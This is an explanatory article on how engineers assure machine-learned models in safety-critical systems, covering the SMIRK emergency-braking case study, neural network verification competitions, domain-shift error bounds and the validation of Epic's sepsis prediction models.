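# Assuring opaque machine-learning models in safety-critical systems

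## What safety assurance requires of software

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other severe harm. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems, most of which depend on software. The makers of such a system have to show in advance that it is acceptably safe in a stated use. Assurance is the resulting confidence in its safety, justified by evidence.

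Many of these systems now also contain machine-learned models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers developed their assurance methods for written rules, so those methods work poorly for learned models, especially when nobody can follow how a model gets from input to output.

An acceptably safe system can still carry some risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level varies with the setting and is very low in commercial aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk on passenger jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

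### From hazard to requirement

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the process with SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians. The published record covers all the work, from a first workshop on hazards to a finished safety argument. SMIRK monitors the road with a radar and a camera and brakes at full force when it is about to hit someone. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against putting it in a real car.

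Safety assurance starts with hazard analysis, a search for ways the system could contribute to an accident. The SMIRK team found two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking when none is there, and calls the second ghost braking. Risk assessment then grades each hazard. Missing a pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it, so the designers could not make SMIRK safe by having it brake in every uncertain case.

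The grading also determines how much work the developers must do. An integrity level is the degree of rigour a standard requires for a function, based on how bad its failure would be. On a scale common across industries, traffic lights at a junction might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on the design. The car industry has its own scale, with D as the highest level, based on how severe the accident would be, how likely the car is to be in a driving situation where it could happen, and how likely it is that the people involved can still avoid harm. The last factor can dominate. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a worked example for systems that keep a car centred in its lane. The hazards ranged from level B to level D as long as the design kept the driver engaged, but all were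 rated D if the driver might not be paying attention.

Likelihood of failure is awkward to use for software, which does not wear out or fail at random as hardware does. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, noted that the aviation software standard grades software by severity of failure alone, and suggested doing the same wherever valid probabilities are lacking.

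Next the team turns hazards into requirements that somebody can test. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" deals with missed pedestrians and the "only if" with ghost braking. From this Borg and colleagues derived numerical targets for the part that recognises pedestrians in the camera image. Whenever the radar puts an object less than four seconds from collision, that part must recognise 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, for instance. (At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.)

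The team took the 93% from a worked example in an existing method, then checked that it suited SMIRK. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers might derive such a figure from scratch, using stop signs. They first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then work out how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, they convert that chance into a rate per frame, at a distance that leaves room to stop. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

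A detector's misses tend to cluster, because successive frames show the same person in the same coat against the same hedge. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector that missed 7% of frames would miss five in a row only about once in 600,000 times. Clustering makes such runs more likely, so SMIRK has a separate requirement on runs of five frames.

All these numbers apply only inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

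### How ordinary code earns confidence

SMIRK combines conventional code with neural networks. A short program calculates the time to collision from the radar signal. If that time is under four seconds, the camera image goes to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians, and a final module applies the brakes.

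The time-to-collision program is conventional, and an engineer can write down exactly what it must do. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the general form: if condition ψ holds before program S runs, then S finishes in a state where condition φ holds. For this program, ψ could be that the radar supplies a distance *d* and a closing speed *v* greater than zero, and φ that the output equals *d*/*v*. Such a precise statement also defines what counts as wrong behaviour.

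Engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement in the specification, and each requirement to a hazard, so code that serves no requirement stands out. Colleagues review the documents and the code. Analysis tools look for faults such as arithmetic overflow without running the program. Testers compare the output with the value required by the specification and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must produce each possible outcome of every decision in the code and of every condition within a decision. If a module brakes when "time is under four seconds and a pedestrian is confirmed", the tests have to include cases where each half is true and where each half is false. Developers also follow restrictive coding rules, such as a ban on recursion, because simpler programs are easier to check.

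These methods have a known weakness. Van Eikema Hommes observed that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from code that departs from them. A program can meet its requirements exactly and still hurt someone because the requirements were wrong.

### Data in place of a specification

Nobody knows how to specify the pedestrian detector's requirement in the detail that code needs. A full high-definition colour frame consists of more than six million numbers, and no one has a rule for determining which combinations of them show a person.

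Supervised learning avoids this problem. People collect a large set of images and label each one with the right answer, here a box around the pedestrian. The training set is a list of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is its label. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* links images to correct labels, and they look for a function *h* that comes close to it. The network starts as a large formula with arbitrary values for its adjustable numbers, the parameters. A training program repeatedly feeds it images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The final parameters determine what the model does, and an engineer who opens the file finds these numbers rather than lines of code that deal with legs or faces.

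The training examples specify the right answer only for the images they contain. For every other image, the developers rely on the model to generalise, which they usually check with held-out data from the same source. The National Academies committee regards the data as the specification of correct behaviour for a learned component, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. Goodloe similarly notes that a developer may have gigabytes of labelled bird photographs and still have no statement of what a hummingbird is.

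Precise specifications are hardest to write for perception. By contrast, engineers already know how to build an aircraft collision-avoidance system conventionally, so they can specify one precisely and check a neural network against that specification.

The SMIRK team could write requirements for the data and trace them to the safety requirements. For example, the images had to show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle at which the camera might capture an upright person. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenes using eight human figures. No requirement excluded girls or women road workers, but the data contained neither because the simulator's catalogue had none.

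### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose, and so whether the requirements were right.

Borg and colleagues trained the detector on figures of two men and a woman in office or casual clothes. They kept figures of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker out of the training data and used them to verify the detector. The verification results, over 208,884 images, were as follows.

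| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the pedestrian detector raised too many false alarms, which could cause ghost braking. The anomaly detector fixed this by rejecting images unlike the training data, but it also rejected real pedestrians. It added 2,762 misses, making the other hazard, missed pedestrians, more frequent, though the totals still passed. Of the added misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only adult man in this data set and a kind of person absent from the training data.

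The last row of the table has a different problem. The written requirement is success in 99% of five-frame runs, so at most 1% may fail, but the team applied a limit of 3% in its results. The measured failure rate of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit. Readers can catch this discrepancy because both the requirement and the result are documented.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked for the cones, spheres and other shapes that represented harmless objects.

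Success of this kind does not settle validation, because people also drive at night. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US rule for new cars, specifies tests with pedestrian mannequins in daylight and in near-total darkness, but not in rain or fog. NHTSA reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It proposed moving the main compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

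A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For SMIRK, the top claim is that the pedestrian component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim rests on narrower ones about the requirements, data, training, tests and installation in the car, each supported by documents. The method the team followed requires 34 such documents, even though the defined environment is a single empty country road. The team also has to state the argument's assumptions, including that the hazard analysis found the right requirements. Anyone who changes the road, the camera or the speed limit has to make the case again.

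An assessor can challenge any step of such an argument, but cannot judge the detector's reasoning by looking inside it. The detector is an opaque model, or black box, meaning people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is built so that people can read how it reaches each output.

Good test results can mislead because of domain shift or spurious correlations. Domain shift is a difference between the data developers use to train and test a model and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging model developed on a university hospital's patients. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data that does not reflect the cause or sign the model is meant to use. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on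 snow in the background to identify bears.

People who work on the problem propose four main approaches to assuring opaque models. The first is to use only interpretable models where lives are at stake, so that reviewers can read the model's reasoning. The second is to keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards with a separate method. The third is to accept a model nobody understands if it does well enough in tests that resemble its real use. The fourth is to surround the model with monitors, limits and safe fallbacks, so that its mistakes do not cause accidents.

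## What cannot be checked when a model is opaque

People call a model opaque for different reasons. Its supplier may keep the parameters secret, so the carmaker that installs the model sees only inputs and outputs. The model may be too complex, since a large image classifier can have more than 100 million parameters and nobody can follow how they combine. It may also lack concepts that people share. A neuron, one of the small units of calculation in a network, may respond to a mixture of edges, colours and textures that has no name and matches no part of a pedestrian.

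Full access to a model removes the secrecy, so an assessor with the parameter file can run the model on any input and record every intermediate value. Computers help with the complexity, because they can calculate with all the parameters at once. But neither access nor computing power shows what the intermediate values mean, so the assessor still cannot judge whether there was a good reason for the output.

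### Traceability and review

Engineers cannot trace the parts of a neural network to requirements the way they trace code. SMIRK's detector has to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres. The team could trace that requirement to training images and tests, but not to particular weights (the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs), because no group of them implements it. Inspecting the weights also would not show which ones respond to something irrelevant, such as snow in the background.

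Review fails for a similar reason. A reviewer can question the threshold in a rule such as "brake if the time to collision is under four seconds", but has no basis for questioning a network weight of 0.0173. Reviewers can still examine the training program, the data documentation and the program that runs the network, but none of these contains the detector's decision rule.

The US military's system safety standard requires more work the more severe a hazard is and the more control the software has over it. Software that could cause a catastrophe with little or no human control falls in the top class, which requires analysis of the code itself. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, who work on system safety for the US Navy, applied the standard to learned functions in weapon systems in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*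 (2021). They concluded that developers probably could not complete the code analysis for a learned function, and recommended giving such functions less control until better methods exist.

### Structural coverage

A very small network shows why structural coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, reveals so little about a learned model. Suppose the network should raise an alarm when two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, differ by more than 0.5. Both readings lie between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

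*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *w* × *h*₂ − 0.5

The alarm sounds if *y* is above 0. With *w* = 1 the network is correct, but suppose training has left *w* at 0.1.

The program that runs this network makes two decisions, apart from counting through the neurons. For each hidden neuron, it checks whether the sum is above 0 and replaces the sum with 0 if not. At the end, it checks whether *y* is above 0. A test with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives *h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 0.5, so the alarm correctly sounds. A test with both readings at 0 gives *y* = −0.5, so the alarm correctly stays off. These two tests produce every outcome of both decisions, but they don't reveal that the network never raises the alarm when *b* is the larger reading. For example, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 gives *y* = −0.4.

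A programmer would have written the rule as "*a* − *b* > 0.5 or *b* − *a* > 0.5". The coverage requirement for the most critical aircraft software would then call for a test in which the second condition is true, and that test would expose a mistake in it. The network runs the same program whatever its weights are, so code coverage cannot show that a case is missing. A network with millions of neurons can use much the same program.

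Testers could instead require every neuron to be active in one test and inactive in another. A third test, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, would meet this requirement and catch the bad weight. But if *w* were 0.6, the network would pass all three tests and still miss cases where *b* exceeds *a* by between 0.5 and about 0.83. Testers also cannot try every combination of active and inactive neurons, because 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰).

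### Finding and repairing a fault

When a conventional program fails, an engineer finds the faulty line, corrects it and rechecks the parts that depend on it. Anyone who understands the alarm network can correct it in the same way, by setting *w* to 1. Training instead adjusts whatever numbers reduce the error on its examples, without locating the fault. If *w* is 0.6 and the developers retrain only on the missed cases, training could leave *w* unchanged and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The network would then catch every case it previously missed, but it would also raise false alarms whenever *a* exceeds *b* by 0.3 to 0.5.

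Nobody can list all the behaviours that depend on a given weight in a large network, so developers cannot recheck only those behaviours after an update. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, therefore ask developers to show that an update which improves one property does not degrade others unacceptably. Developers will have to show this often. The National Academies committee expects systems on open roads to keep meeting new kinds of vehicle, each requiring new data and retraining.

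### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. If *c*(*x*) is the class that the network assigns to input *x*, the network is locally robust at *x* when

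*c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. Each colour value in a typical digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8. The definition does not require the answer to be correct, so a network that misses a pedestrian in *x* and in every slightly altered version of *x* is still locally robust at *x*.

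A verifier works with ranges of values. For the alarm network at *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, with ε = 0.1, *a* lies between 0.8 and 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 0.2, so *a* − *b* lies between 0.6 and 1. Then *h*₁ lies in the same range and *h*₂ is zero, so *y* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Since *y* is always above 0, the alarm sounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

In larger networks, the calculated ranges become too wide to show whether the property holds. The verifier then splits the problem, for instance into one case where a particular neuron is active and one where it is not, and checks each separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers run with a time limit and return a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

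The same technique can check any property that engineers can state in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Given the full alarm rule, a verifier would find the fault at *w* = 0.6 that the coverage tests missed. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers could write down ten properties that the advice should have.

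Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the method now scales. The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools and 30 sets. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of those sets.

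| Networks | Size | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some queries took days and some never finished. Three tools now answer all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The VGG16 result shows that these methods can now handle a large network for at least some queries, which qualifies the National Academies committee's 2025 statement that they do not scale to large networks.

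The regions remain small, however. Some of the VGG16 queries allow only one pixel to change. In another set of problems, where a robot's camera moves slightly, the proofs cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian taking one step changes the image far more than such a movement does.

Training a network to be provably robust also reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66% at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35%.

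A proof can also be wrong if the tool that produced it is faulty. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but that set leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other sets, and they hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

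Even a sound proof usually assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, whereas the computer running the network in a car rounds its numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a function, common in networks, whose output should never fall as its input rises but sometimes does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Verifiers can also help explain single outputs. A verified explanation is a set of input values, such as pixels, that, if held constant, guarantee that no change of up to ε in the others can alter the answer. Computing one takes many verification queries, so earlier methods worked only on very small networks or inputs. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons by separating the pixels that were shown to matter from those on which the verifier ran out of time. For one handwritten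 digit, the usual method had marked so much of the image that the explanation conveyed little.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

SMIRK's makers would like a proof that the detector finds every pedestrian, but a verifier needs that property as a formula. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the general form:

for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)).

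Here *A* stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, *M*(*i*) for the model's output and *G* for the requirement that output must meet. For the alarm network, *A* is the assumption that both readings lie between 0 and 1, and *G* is the requirement that the alarm sound exactly when they differ by more than 0.5. For a pedestrian detector, *G* would have to be the requirement that the model report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one.

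Developers can make this requirement more precise, as SMIRK's developers did by specifying distances and runs of consecutive frames. Burton notes that they also have to decide what counts as a pedestrian and how much of one may be hidden. But these terms describe the street, and the verifier needs a condition on pixel values. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between these two kinds of description the embedding gap. A formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

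Local robustness avoids the difficulty by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. Another approach is to attach a second network that generates images. In one problem set in the 2026 competition, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for variations in the scene, and the controller uses that image. The verifier can therefore prove statements about positions and headings, but the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself an opaque model.

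### Uncertainty in the safety argument

Without a proof for all inputs, developers have to argue from tests and other evidence that failures are rare enough. Burton and Herd use a four-level scale to assess how much confidence such an argument deserves. The lowest level concerns randomness in the world. The second concerns the precision of a measurement, which a confidence interval expresses. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the highest concerns whether anyone understands what produces the results. Numbers are useful at the lower levels, but the highest depends largely on judgement.

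SMIRK's many verification images leave little sampling error, but testing on them cannot show whether a few simulated people adequately represent the real people on a country road, or why the detector fails.

Burton and Herd apply the scale to a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and find that the most serious uncertainty is in how a pedestrian is defined. They suggest restricting where the system operates, continuing to collect evidence in use, and requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. They also examine anomaly detectors like SMIRK's, which reject unfamiliar inputs. Developers cannot see why the network made a given error, so they struggle to show that an unfamiliar input caused it. This makes it hard to show that rejecting such inputs would prevent similar errors.

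Only part of this uncertainty comes from opacity. A readable model would make the causes of errors easier to find, but its developers would still have no formal definition of a pedestrian. By contrast, engineers can specify much of what the ACAS Xu networks should do, even though nobody can read them.

### The comparison with large conventional programs

Nobody fully understands a large conventional program either. It may contain millions of lines written by many teams, and parts that each work as specified can still interact badly. The assurance of ordinary software has therefore never depended on one person understanding all of it, and it would be unfair to require that for a neural network.

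Conventional assurance depends on people being able to understand any part of a system when they need to. An engineer can open one module, read its requirement, check the code against it and work out what the module passes on to others, which lets hundreds of people share the work. A neural network has layers, but nobody can say what the seventh layer should output, so reviewers cannot divide the work the same way. Verification tools reflect the difference. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth annual competition for tools that check conventional programs. Ladner and colleagues describe research on verifying traditionally designed systems as successful, but verifying neural networks as an open problem.

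In some respects a neural network is easier to check than conventional software. Most image classifiers perform the same series of calculations on every input, so engineers can predict their running time and memory use. Burton accepts that established methods suit the software that trains and runs a model, but objects that they do not find errors that come from what the model has learned.

The comparison holds best for tangled programs that even their maintainers struggle to follow. Restrictive coding rules help prevent such code. For a learned model, the nearest equivalent is a rule requiring developers to use a simpler kind of model.

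## How domain shift invalidates test results

Developers who have to rely on tests instead of proof usually test the model on labelled examples held out from training. The result predicts the error rate in service only if the test examples come from the same distribution as those the model processes in service.

### The assumption behind a held-out test

Let *S*, the source domain, be the conditions that produced the training and test data, and let *T*, the target domain, be the conditions of actual use. The error of a model *h* in the source domain is the probability that it gives the wrong answer there:

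εₛ(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*], for an input *x* and correct answer *y* drawn from *S*.

The held-out test estimates εₛ(*h*), often very precisely. If a model makes 145 errors on 10,000 independent images, its estimated error is 1.45%, plus or minus about 0.23 percentage points. But safety depends on εₜ(*h*), the error in use. Testing on more images from *S* makes the estimate of εₛ(*h*) more precise but does not reduce the difference between εₛ(*h*) and εₜ(*h*).

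*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that *S* and *T* are the same. According to the National Academies committee, most machine-learning theory depends on this assumption and no longer holds when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

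Conventional code depends less on this assumption, because an engineer can see what affects its output. SMIRK's time-to-collision program divides distance by closing speed, so daylight doesn't affect its output. Results from daytime tests therefore also hold at night, as long as the radar works. However, nobody can read the pedestrian detector to find out how much it depends on daylight.

### Three kinds of shift

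In the table below, *p* stands for probabilities in the source domain and *q* for probabilities in the target domain. The expression *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) means the probability of answer *y* given input *x*.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | inputs: *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) | *q*(*y* ∣ *x*) = *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | A camera system trained by day works at night |
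| Label shift | frequency of outcomes: *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*) | *q*(*x* ∣ *y*) = *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) | Pneumonia becomes more common |
| Concept shift | relation of input to outcome: *q*(*y* ∣ *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) | A "60" sign means km/h in France and mph in Britain |

The pneumonia example comes from *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), and the figures here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose a classifier detects 60% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 99% of other patients. When 1% of patients have pneumonia, it misclassifies about 1.4% of patients and misses 4 cases per 1,000 patients. When 20% have it, the same classifier misclassifies about 8.8% of patients and misses 80 cases per 1,000 patients.

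*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and describes the difference between it and covariate shift as subtle. The inputs change in both cases, because more X-rays show pneumonia when the disease becomes more common. The distinction matters when developers try to correct their test results. Under label shift, they can recalculate the error from the new frequency of the disease, as above. Under covariate shift, they can reweight the old results to match the new mix of inputs, provided the old test included every kind of input in that mix. Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift, which makes some of the old labels wrong.

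Real changes often combine these kinds. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that stops working with staff and starts working with patients. Both its sensor inputs and their meaning may change.

### A detector by day and by night

Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of day scenes and 10% of night scenes. If 95% of the test scenes are by day, the test gives

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

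If half the scenes in service are at night, the error there is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

The error rate is nearly four times as high, although the unchanged model performs exactly as before on each kind of scene. If the requirement is an error rate of at most 2%, the detector passes the test, but it meets the requirement in service only while less than about 11% of scenes are at night.

Training can make a model less accurate in some conditions than in others. The National Academies committee explains that training usually minimises the average error, which small improvements on common cases reduce more than large improvements on rare ones. The committee wants developers to set and verify an accuracy target for each scenario instead. With separate error figures for day and night, for example, anyone can calculate the error for any mix of the two.

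Estimating a separate error rate for each condition requires enough data from each one. If 5% of the scenes in a 10,000-scene test are at night, the night error rate is estimated from 500 scenes and has an uncertainty of about ±2.6 percentage points. A test with no fog scenes cannot measure the error rate in fog.

### What a mathematical bound can guarantee

Developers would like to calculate a limit on the error in a new domain without testing there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for models that answer yes or no:

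εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error in the old domain. The second, ½*d*, is a distance between the domains. Two models of the same type as *h*, such as two versions of a network with different parameters, may disagree at different rates in *S* and *T*, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those rates that any such pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors in the two domains that any single model of that type can achieve.

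The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the model that achieves this lowest total. In the new domain, the error rate of *h* is at most that of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate differs from the one in the old domain by at most ½*d*. In the old domain, the two disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound.

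To estimate the distance between two domains, developers need inputs from both but no labels. They train a classifier to tell which domain an input came from, and the more accurate it is, the greater the distance. They cannot do this for an unseen domain because they have no inputs from it.

Even when inputs are available, the bound may be too high to be useful. For example, when a detector moves from day to night, one network of its type might report a pedestrian in every dark image, and another might never report one. They disagree on every night image and no day image, so ½*d* reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, although the detector in the example above errs on only 10% of night scenes.

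Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds another term to the bound on the error rate, and this term grows with the flexibility of the type of model. If developers have 100,000 unlabelled images from each domain and use a type of model with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 1,000, which is low for an image network, this term alone is about 2 at 95% confidence. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

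The term λ cannot be calculated without labels from the new domain. Suppose a model sees a "60" sign and has to decide whether 90 km/h is too fast. The answer is yes in France and no in Britain, where the limit is about 97 km/h. If the images look the same in both countries, the distance between the domains is zero, and a model trained in France may make no errors there but will always be wrong in Britain. The bound still holds because any model that is right in one country is wrong in the other, which makes λ equal to 1, but finding this out requires the British answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that calculating λ usually requires some labelled data from the target domain. Developers who have a good sample of such data can measure the model's error on it directly.

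Ben-David and colleagues make no strong assumption about how the two domains are related, so their bound on error is relative to the best joint model, not absolute. The bound is most useful when there is good reason to believe one model can do well in both domains.

Later work makes the bound easier to estimate but still needs labels. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that earlier measures of concept shift are undefined where the two domains do not overlap, because inputs that occur in only one domain have no answers in the other to compare. They instead pair each input with similar ones from the other domain and compare the answers. They tested the method on a contest to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, training on 60 enzyme families and applying the model to 120 others. The estimated bound followed the actual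 error closely and showed that most of the difficulty came from concept shift. The bound was looser on photographs, drawings and other styles of picture. The method can help developers learn why a model fails in a new domain once they have labelled examples from it.

### Where shift comes from

The National Academies committee describes three practical causes. The first is that the training data leave out some conditions the system has to work in. A sign reader trained on clear pictures of stop signs, for example, will have trouble with signs in harsh weather. The second is simulation, which developers often use because real examples of rare and dangerous events are hard to collect. SMIRK's training and test images came from the same simulator, so its results give no direct evidence of how it would perform with a real camera. The third is a change in the mix of cases, as in the day and night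 example.

The system's own equipment can also change. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start to blur, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and a program that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. The road or the patient may be as the developers expected, but the model receives different numbers.

### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, many without testing it on their own patients.

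Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

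The move to a new hospital explains only part of this difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted on it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores calculated after treatment began. With a different definition, the same patient record can have a different correct answer, as in concept shift. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

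Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use over 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had all adjusted it this way. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

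| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But results still varied widely between sites, even after local adjustment. Michigan has to lower the threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. The model ranks patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis in Oregon because sepsis is more than three times as common there.

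The researchers suggest several reasons for the variation. The model probably detects sepsis that begins outside hospital more easily than sepsis that begins during a stay, and the proportions of the two differ between sites. Laboratory routines also matter. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

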